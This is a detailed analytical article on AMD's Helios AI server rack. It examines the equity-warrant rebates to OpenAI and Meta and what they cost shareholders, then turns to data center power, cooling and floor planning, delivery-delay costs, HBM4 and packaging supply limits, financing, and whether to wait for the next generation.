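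Public estimates of the Meta deal are closer to SemiAnalysis's figure. Fortune (2026) put its value at up to $100 billion, which would make the full rebate 96 percent. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, forecast "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" on a call about the deal (AMD, 2026), which fits both $15 billion and $24 billion. The 105 percent figure is therefore plausible as a maximum share of AMD's revenue, but a customer's saving on the complete rack is probably smaller.

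Even a rebate of 105 percent of the full rack price would leave the cost per token positive, although Shan and colleagues also say the rebate makes it "practically negative". In the earlier cost example, a Helios GPU costs $2.55 an hour, including $2.08 for the rack. A 105 percent rebate would leave $0.37 an hour, because the customer still pays for electricity and the scale-out network. A 66 percent rebate would leave about $1.18. Buildings, staff and interest would add to both figures.

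A rebate this large makes it hard to judge the hardware from OpenAI's decision to buy it. Suppose a Rubin GPU costs $2.55 an hour, the same as a Helios GPU before the rebate. OpenAI, which would pay $1.18 for Helios after the rebate, would save money even if each Helios GPU produced only half as many tokens as a Rubin GPU. A company without a warrant would then pay twice as much per token with Helios as with Rubin.

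The customer also has to wait for the shares. It pays for a gigawatt before the first tranche vests and may not earn the last until 2030. For a company that discounts future income at 10 percent a year, a dollar of shares received in four years is worth 68 cents today. OpenAI would have to buy an average of about 1.5 gigawatts a year from late 2026 to collect all the shares before its warrant expires.

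### What the rebate is worth at today's share price

AMD's shares traded at $448.31 on the morning of December 4, 2026, after falling almost 9 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). They would have to rise 34 percent to reach $600.

They had been above that level two months earlier. EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) gives an all-time high of about $658.52 on October 6 and a November low of $370.40. At those prices, the value of 160 million shares fell from about $105 billion to $59 billion in less than two months.

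It isn't clear whether October's high met the price condition for the last tranche. The undisclosed terms may require the share price to stay above $600 for some time, or to be above $600 after the customer has bought six gigawatts. The table shows how much this could matter. Every row assumes the customer buys all six gigawatts and sells its shares at the price shown.

| Shares earned | Share price | Value | Share of $91.4 billion in purchases | Share of $146 billion in purchases |
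|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 million | $600 | $96.0 billion | 105% | 66% |
| All 160 million | $448.31 | $71.7 billion | 78% | 49% |
| Five-sixths | $448.31 | $59.8 billion | 65% | 41% |
| Half | $448.31 | $35.9 billion | 39% | 25% |
| Half | $300 | $24.0 billion | 26% | 16% |

The second row is possible only if the customer meets the $600 condition and sells its shares when AMD's stock is back at $448.31. The third row assumes six equal tranches, of which only the last does not vest. The lower purchase total follows from SemiAnalysis's 105 percent figure, and the higher one from the reported rack price.

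If AMD's share price falls, the rebate shrinks, because the customer may earn fewer shares and each share is worth less. If Helios production went badly and investors sold AMD's stock, OpenAI could therefore face late racks and a smaller rebate at the same time.

Even so, a customer that earned half the shares at the current share price would get back a quarter of the cost of its racks on the more cautious estimate. Most Helios buyers have no disclosed right to a comparable discount.

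### Who pays for the discount

AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost of the discount because their stake in the company shrinks. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares outstanding at the end of April 2026, according to its quarterly report (AMD, 2026). If both customers earned all their shares, AMD would issue another 320 million. The two customers would then own about 16 percent of the enlarged company if they kept the shares.

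AMD would receive $3.2 million for shares worth $192 billion at $600 each. AMD has already announced the warrants, so today's share price should reflect some of their expected cost. Shareholders are counting on the added sales, and the customers' help improving AMD's software, to be worth more than the stake they give up.

东方财富网's report on the November earnings call describes large adjustments for changes in the warrants' estimated value. These raise or lower AMD's profit under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, but no cash changes hands, so they don't affect free cash flow. AMD also excludes them from its "non-GAAP" results. Its fourth-quarter gross margin forecast of about 55 percent is a non-GAAP figure.

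Filings Digest (2026) argues that, compared with cutting GPU prices, the warrants let AMD postpone the cost of winning customers and protect its gross margin. A price cut would reduce AMD's cash income immediately, while a warrant costs shareholders later. For tax purposes, though, AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as "a sales discount or allowance". That is also a reasonable economic description, so judging what customers pay for Helios from AMD's results requires the GAAP figures and the notes on the warrants as well as the headline margin.

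### Do the deals overstate demand?

If AMD's warrants give a customer shares worth most of the purchase price, the order doesn't prove that the customer would have paid that price without them. Filings Digest calls the arrangement vendor financing, in which a supplier helps a customer pay for the supplier's products. ABI Research discusses the related criticism that such investments are "circular". A large order can raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrant more valuable and helps the customer pay for more GPUs.

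AMD has a good answer to part of this objection. OpenAI and Meta earn no shares for announcing a plan. The first tranche requires a full gigawatt of hardware, which costs about $24 billion at the reported rack price. The customer also has to provide buildings and electricity, so buying the GPUs without a use for them would be an expensive gamble on AMD's stock.

Real purchases still don't show how much a customer would buy without the rebate. OpenAI's order is good evidence that AMD will sell many racks and that OpenAI's engineers will work on the software. But because OpenAI gets the rebate, its order does little to show other buyers that Helios is better value than Vera Rubin at list price.

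Orders from customers without warrants would be stronger evidence, so Oracle's 50,000 GPUs and Vultr's order may be more informative than the much larger deals, although cloud companies also depend on their tenants' demand and may have private discounts. Anthropic is harder to classify because AMD's launch release mentions no warrant for it, but Shan and colleagues refer once to an equity-based rebate for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

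AMD's more recent forecasts suggest that demand is growing. In November, Su said customers had enlarged their plans for both EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs since the previous quarter. AMD expected total revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027, with server CPU revenue doubling and AI revenue growing even faster. Some of this forecast growth will come from customers with warrants. Follow-on orders from OpenAI and Meta after they have used their first racks will be stronger evidence of demand than either company's original six-gigawatt target, especially if AMD's share price is too low to make the next tranche of warrants attractive.

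### Why customers want a second supplier

Large buyers have good reason to order from AMD even if they expect Nvidia's rack to be somewhat better, because a customer with only one supplier has little choice if that supplier raises prices or delivers late. According to ICT Business, Mark Zuckerberg called the AMD deal an important step as Meta seeks to diversify.

Being able to buy from AMD can help a company negotiate a much lower bill from Nvidia. If a company spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia hardware and uses the AMD option to get a 5 percent discount, it saves $1 billion a year, enough to buy about 190 Helios racks. But Nvidia has to believe the company might switch, so a company that has already run its own models on AMD hardware, as Anthropic has, is in a stronger position than one that has only asked AMD for a quote.

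Buying from a second supplier also makes it less likely that a problem with one design will stop a company's whole expansion. In 2026, Nvidia had trouble getting HBM4 that was fast enough for Rubin, while AMD's reported problems were with cables, retimers and rack assembly.

Splitting an order between AMD and Nvidia protects a customer less when both suppliers need the same parts. AMD said in November that demand exceeded supply, and named wafers, substrates, HBM and advanced packaging as limits on output. Both companies buy HBM4 and rely on TSMC. If memory makers can't produce enough, splitting the order may only change which of the customer's racks arrive late.

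Open standards make it somewhat easier to keep two suppliers. A company that learns to operate Ethernet-based clusters or builds to Meta's rack specification can use some of that work with other vendors' equipment. Shared software also helps, since ABI Research expects much of the work on ROCm's libraries and kernels for Meta to be useful for other customers. But AMD still makes the processors in Helios, so a company that replaced Nvidia entirely with AMD would still depend on one supplier.

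AMD also has to compete for the role of second supplier. According to 东方财富网's account of the call, its customers weigh Helios against chips they design themselves. OpenAI has already chosen AMD's EPYC CPUs to run alongside its first custom accelerators. AMD earns money from those systems, but they need fewer of its GPUs. Microsoft's earlier departure also shows that large customers can leave when the hardware or software disappoints them.

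Smaller companies benefit less from having two suppliers. They have to pay for two sets of spare parts, software tests and trained staff, but their orders are too small to put much pressure on Nvidia. They may also have to wait behind AMD's largest customers. AMD would need to produce an estimated 270 racks a week for its 2027 plans, and at that rate, the gigawatt OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy would alone take about 17 weeks of output.

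## Planning data centers around Helios in 2026 and 2027

In its design brief for Helios, AMD promises to show planners what a deployment requires "before data center decisions are locked". But AMD lets manufacturers and large cloud companies adapt the design, so planners should get the final figures from whoever sells the rack.

### Floor and power

A Helios rack is 120 centimeters wide, twice the width of a standard Open Compute rack. The version AMD showed in January 2026 weighs nearly 7,000 pounds (about 3.2 metric tons), according to ServeTheHome's *AMD’s EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display*. Assuming a depth of about 1.2 meters, the rack puts roughly 2,200 kilograms on each square meter it covers (450 pounds per square foot). The floor has to bear that load along the whole route from the loading dock, including ramps and elevators. Doorways and aisles designed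 for narrower racks may be too tight.

On launch day, AMD and Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, released a building design for Helios. Mining Weekly's *Schneider Electric and AMD Release First Helios Platform Reference Design* (2026) gives a maximum of 246 kilowatts per rack. The earlier estimate, based on an Nvidia benchmark, was 216 kilowatts. Actual use may often be closer to 216 kilowatts, but the building's wiring has to handle 246.

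The GPUs use most of that power. AMD (2026) lists a maximum of 2,500 watts for each MI455X, or 180 kilowatts for all 72. The other 66 kilowatts cover the CPUs, switches, network cards and losses in power conversion.

Power shelves feed a 50-volt busbar, a metal bar that supplies power to the trays. At 246 kilowatts, the busbar carries about 4,900 amperes. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, which helps explain why AMD cools even the busbar with liquid.

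The planner also has to decide how much spare power equipment to buy. AMD supports three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Capacity needed for a 246 kW rack |
|---|---|---|
| N+1 | One more shelf than the load requires | 287 kW, if six shelves carry the load |
| 4M3 ("4 to make 3") | Four equal groups, any three of which can carry the load | 328 kW |
| N+N | Two complete sets | 492 kW |

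N+1 is the cheapest and covers the failure of one shelf. But if all the shelves draw on one supply from the building, losing that supply stops the rack. N+N can survive this with two separate supplies, but it requires buying everything twice. 4M3 needs only a third more capacity than the load, but the building has to provide four supplies to get the full benefit. A training job that frequently saves its progress can tolerate an occasional stop better than a service with users waiting.

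Capacitors in the rack store enough energy for an orderly shutdown if the building loses power. An operator who wants the rack to keep running through an outage still needs batteries and generators.

### Removing the heat

Liquid carries away about 89 percent of the rack's heat according to AMD, and up to 84 percent in Schneider Electric's design. At the rack's full power of 246 kilowatts, that leaves between 27 and 39 kilowatts for the room's air to remove. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) describes 246 kilowatts as roughly 20 times the density of a conventional company rack, so the remaining heat equals the output of two or three ordinary racks. Sizing the air cooling for 39 kilowatts per rack is safer. In a hall with 42 racks, the difference between the two estimates is about half a megawatt.

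ServeTheHome reports that each rack needs 385 liters of coolant a minute to remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat. At that rate, 42 racks need about 16,000 liters a minute. If the coolant holds as much heat per liter as water, it leaves the rack about 9°C warmer than it entered. Halving the flow would double that rise, so the pumps need backups as much as the power supply does.

Schneider Electric's design covers clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts, enough for 42 racks with little power left over. For older buildings, it offers rear-door heat exchangers, which are radiators on the back of the rack that cool the air before it enters the room.

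The companies claim a PUE as low as 1.12 at full load. PUE is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Fierce Network gives an industry average of about 1.5. A building with 10.4 megawatts of computing equipment would draw 11.6 megawatts at a PUE of 1.12 and 15.6 megawatts at 1.5.

Rob Bunger, who works on data center designs at Schneider Electric, told Fierce Network that the blueprint could save months of design work. That is plausible, especially for a company building its first liquid-cooled hall. But AMD and Schneider Electric checked the electrical and cooling design with simulation software, and so far only against US standards. A planner in Europe or Asia has to adapt the blueprint or wait for the international version.

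### Using a hall built for Nvidia racks

Fierce Network reports that reference designs for Nvidia's older GB200 NVL72 support 132 kilowatts per rack, little more than half of what a Helios rack needs. A Helios rack therefore can't simply replace a GB200 rack. But it is also about twice as wide, so the two need similar power per meter of row.

Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters* is a good test case. It describes a hall for three clusters of 1,152 GB200 GPUs each, or 48 racks in total. At 132 kilowatts each, the racks use 6,336 of the 7,392 kilowatts and leave 1,056 for other equipment.

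| | Original plan | Converted to Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 48 GB200 | 24 Helios |
| GPUs | 3,456 | 1,728 |
| Power for the racks | 6,336 kW | 5,904 kW |
| Peak dense FP4 | 35 exaflops | 70 exaflops |

The hall has enough power and about enough row length for 24 Helios racks. The hall would then have half as many GPUs as before but twice the peak computing speed. The conversion would still be a large job, because each new rack position needs almost twice the electrical supply of an old one and coolant pipes sized to match, and the floor has to bear the heavier racks.

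If Helios replaced Vera Rubin along the same rows, a hall built for Vera Rubin would run out of space with almost half its power unused. Nvidia's benchmark figures imply that a full Vera Rubin rack uses about 227 kilowatts, nearly as much as Helios, in about half the width. A hall built for Helios could take one Vera Rubin rack in each position, with enough width and roughly the right power and cooling. A planner who wants to be able to use either rack should therefore space the positions for Helios, accept a larger hall, and check both companies' requirements for coolant and connectors.

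Helios is a poor choice for a hall with only air cooling. Tom's Hardware notes that AMD offers other platforms for putting its new GPUs in existing data centers.

### How many racks fit in a gigawatt

The number depends on what the gigawatt includes. This table uses a rack price of $5.25 million, the midpoint of the reported range. The last row reserves 14 percent of the computing power for storage, network switches and other equipment, the same share as in the GB200 hall.

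| What the gigawatt covers | Racks | GPUs | Cost of the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks using an estimated 216 kW | 4,630 | 333,000 | $24.3 billion |
| Racks at their 246 kW maximum | 4,065 | 293,000 | $21.3 billion |
| Racks and building, with a PUE of 1.12 | 3,630 | 261,000 | $19.1 billion |
| Racks, building and other computing equipment | 3,110 | 224,000 | $16.3 billion |

A "gigawatt of Helios" can therefore mean from 3,110 to 4,630 racks. A buyer should specify the number of GPUs in the contract and use gigawatts only for the electricity supply.

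The same uncertainty applies to the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. At the maximum of 246 kilowatts per rack, these deployments would take about 12,200 racks costing $64 billion, or 235 racks a week. If the 3 gigawatts cover whole sites rather than just the racks, the total falls to about 9,300 racks, or 180 a week. Part of the plan may also be for Meta's half-size chip, which would change the count.

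At 235 racks a week, an order for 42 racks takes up little more than a day of output. The buyer's delivery date therefore depends less on total production than on its place in the queue behind the largest customers.

### What a late delivery costs

If a 10.4-megawatt hall is ready in January 2027, Helios racks could arrive on time, since Peddie reports that Supermicro began shipping the systems in early November 2026. But Fierce Network expected volume shipments only in 2027, and SemiAnalysis forecast mass production by the second quarter. Planners could therefore reasonably allow for a delay of one or two quarters.

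The example below assumes that the hall cost $12 million per megawatt, or $125 million in total, and that the owner pays it off over 15 years at 8 percent interest. The 42 racks cost $220.5 million, and the owner plans to use them for four years.

| Payment and use of the racks | One quarter late | Two quarters late |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays on delivery | $3.6 million | $7.3 million |
| Buyer paid in advance, and the racks still work for four years | $8.1 million | $16.1 million |
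| Buyer paid in advance, and the racks retire on the original date | $17.4 million | $34.9 million |

The first row is the cost of the empty hall. The second adds interest on the money spent on racks. The third leaves out interest and instead adds the share of the racks' purchase price that the buyer gets no use from. The third row is realistic if newer hardware makes the racks uneconomic at a fixed date, however late they started. None of the rows includes lost profit, which would add $6.6 million a quarter if the operator expected to earn a dollar of profit per GPU-hour.

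These costs can cancel much of what Helios is supposed to save. At the earlier estimate of $2.55 per GPU-hour, the 42 racks cost about $16.9 million a quarter. If Helios delivers the 30 percent more tokens per dollar that AMD claims, getting the same output from Vera Rubin would cost $81 million more over four years. A two-quarter delay in the third row would cancel 43 percent of that saving. If Helios's advantage is only 10 percent, the saving is $27 million, less than the delay would cost. This comparison assumes that Nvidia delivers on time, which it may not.

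### Protecting the plan against delay

Contract terms cost the least, if a buyer can get them. The most useful term is payment after each rack passes an acceptance test at the buyer's site, which moves the buyer from the third row of the table to the first. The contract should also state how many working racks are due each month, because if it gives only a starting date, the seller can deliver one rack and then pause.

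A buyer can also use the table to help set a penalty for late delivery. The empty hall costs about $6,700 per missing rack per week, and the worst case about $32,000. The buyer should also ask for the right to cancel after a fixed delay or exchange the order for a newer rack.

It matters who signs the contract, because a rack manufacturer can't deliver without GPUs, regardless of what it has agreed to. The buyer should ask for evidence that AMD has allocated chips to the order. But while AMD can't meet demand, a small buyer may have to accept the seller's terms.

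A company can also protect itself by finishing halls one at a time. If it completes four of the example halls together and the racks are two quarters late, the empty space costs $29 million, even if it pays for the racks only on delivery. If it has finished only the first hall, that cost is $7.3 million plus interest on whatever the halls share, such as a substation. However, the racks might arrive on schedule before the other halls are ready. Ordering transformers and cooling equipment early, but installing them late, reduces that risk.

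Splitting the order between AMD and Nvidia also helps, unless a shortage of HBM4 delays both. Putting each company's racks in a separate hall makes the most sense, because a large training job runs best on identical GPUs.

### The parts that limit supply

Three gigawatts of standard Helios racks, at 246 kilowatts each, would need about 878,000 MI455X GPUs. These GPUs would contain 7 million compute dies and 10.5 million stacks of HBM4.

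AMD's Venice CPUs use the same 2-nanometer process as the MI455X's compute dies. AMD expects server CPU revenue to double in 2027, so its CPUs and GPUs will compete for the same wafers. TensorWave quotes Lisa Su as saying that the MI455X also uses 3-nanometer silicon. A shortage of either kind would delay finished GPUs.

Advanced packaging joins the 12 dies and 12 memory stacks, and small error rates add up over 24 pieces. If each piece joins correctly 99.9 percent of the time, 98 percent of the packages are good. At 99 percent, only 79 percent are, and a bad package can waste memory and silicon that worked before assembly. These rates are illustrative, but because of such losses, more wafers don't automatically mean more GPUs.

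If SemiAnalysis is right, AMD has dropped the slower second tier of memory it once planned for Helios because memory is in short supply. The tier would have used LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory common in phones and laptops, to add up to 72 TB per rack. That is more than twice the rack's HBM4 capacity and enough to hold about 5,600 idle conversations of the size in the earlier example. Without that tier, operators have to keep idle conversations in CPU memory or on storage drives, and those running services built around long-running agents may need to budget for more of both.

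The lower-memory MI450X uses eight stacks of HBM4, compared with 12 in the MI455X, so the same supply of stacks could go into 50 percent more GPUs. Peddie expects the MI450X to cost less, although AMD has given no price or availability date.

The MI450X's reported memory bandwidth looks hard to achieve. Peddie reports that it keeps the MI455X's full 23.3 TB/s. With only eight stacks, each memory pin would have to run at 11.4 Gbit/s, compared with 7.6 in the MI455X. Nvidia planned 10.7 Gbit/s for Rubin and had to settle for 9.4. The MI450X would need fewer stacks but much faster ones, which are likely to be scarcer. Until AMD ships it, a planner shouldn't count on it as a quick way around the memory shortage.

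A buyer should also make sure that the seller can't substitute MI450Xs for MI455Xs. A trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 fits on two GPUs of either kind, but it leaves 333 GB for conversations on two MI455Xs and only 45 GB on two MI450Xs.

Supply shows some signs of improving. *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that AMD was already dealing with higher component prices and tight supply in August. By November it had secured more supply for 2027, according to 东方财富网's translation of the earnings call. The same article lists rising HBM prices as a pressure on AMD's profits, so rack prices could stay high even if deliveries speed up.

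### Electricity and financing

A site with a gigawatt of computing equipment needs at least 1.12 gigawatts from the grid or its own power plant, based on Schneider Electric's best PUE. Owning land near a power line doesn't guarantee that supply. The planner needs to know the date on which the utility will deliver full power and how much will be available before then. If half the power is available a year before the rest, that is another reason to build in phases.

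The analyst who brought up the 3 gigawatts in November asked whether AMD's customers would have the land and financing for them. According to Kovar, Su replied that AMD had "good visibility into 2027 land, power" and other infrastructure, and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to. This is evidence that the plan consists of specific sites, but those sites could still get their power late, and Su doesn't mention financing in the reply Kovar quotes. 东方财富网 lists capital, power and buildings among the limits on how fast AMD's leading customers can expand.

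Financing became a bigger concern in the fall. Dina (2026) reported in *AMD earnings* a week of selling in AI chip shares before AMD's results, and AMD's stock fell more than 40 percent between its October high and November low. Falling shares make it harder for a young cloud company to raise money by selling stock and may lead lenders to ask for higher interest, but they don't cancel signed orders.

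Racks, scale-out network and buildings for one gigawatt of computing equipment would cost about $36 billion, using the earlier network estimate and the same $12 million per megawatt for buildings. Three gigawatts would cost $107 billion. If customers borrowed the full amount, each extra percentage point of interest would add about $1.1 billion a year.

AMD has limited cash to help its customers. Dina reports that AMD agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta around the time Meta's first racks came online. That is almost twice AMD's free cash flow for the third quarter. The largest technology companies can pay for data centers from their other businesses, so a shortage of financing would probably affect smaller cloud companies first. It could also free up some racks for buyers who still have money.

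### Buying now or waiting for the next rack

According to AMD's July roadmap, its next GPUs, the MI500 series due in 2027, will go into a rack called Helios 500 with new Verano CPUs and new network chips. On the November call, Su described the MI500 as another major leap in performance and said AMD was tuning it with several frontier labs for multi-gigawatt sites.

The first Helios 500 racks, due in 2027, will probably arrive late that year, with large numbers following in 2028. The current Helios was promised for 2026, but as of November most of its production increase was still to come. Helios 500 may avoid some of the current rack's assembly problems, but its new GPU, CPU and network could cause others.

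Suppose a company has $220.5 million for racks and will replace them in mid-2031 whatever it buys. Racks that start work in mid-2027 will run for four years. If the company waits a year for the next rack, those racks will run for only three, so they have to produce a third more per dollar each year to match the total. If the example hall stands empty during the wait, the $14.6 million cost reduces the rack budget and raises the required gain to 43 percent.

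The next generation could well reach that. The MI455X has four times the peak FP4 speed of the MI355X, though that comparison doesn't account for price. But the calculation also treats output in 2027 as worth no more than output in 2030. A company with customers waiting would lose their business if it delayed buying, and a lab that needs a model next year can't train it on a rack that arrives in 2028.

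The next racks may also need a different building. Data Center Frontier describes an Nvidia roadmap that leads to racks of several hundred kilowatts and pushes the industry toward higher-voltage power. A 500-kilowatt rack would use as much power as two Helios positions. It would need 10,000 amperes at 50 volts, compared with 625 at 800 volts. AMD's July roadmap lists the main chips in Helios 500 but not the rack's power.

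For a hall that will have electricity by mid-2027, a current rack is usually the better choice, and the buyer should compare Helios and Vera Rubin on firm delivery dates as well as price. The owner of a hall that opens in 2028 doesn't need to choose a rack yet, but can secure the grid connection now, build a strong floor, and install main coolant pipes with spare capacity. The cables and hoses to each rack can wait until the order is signed and the rack's power rating is published.
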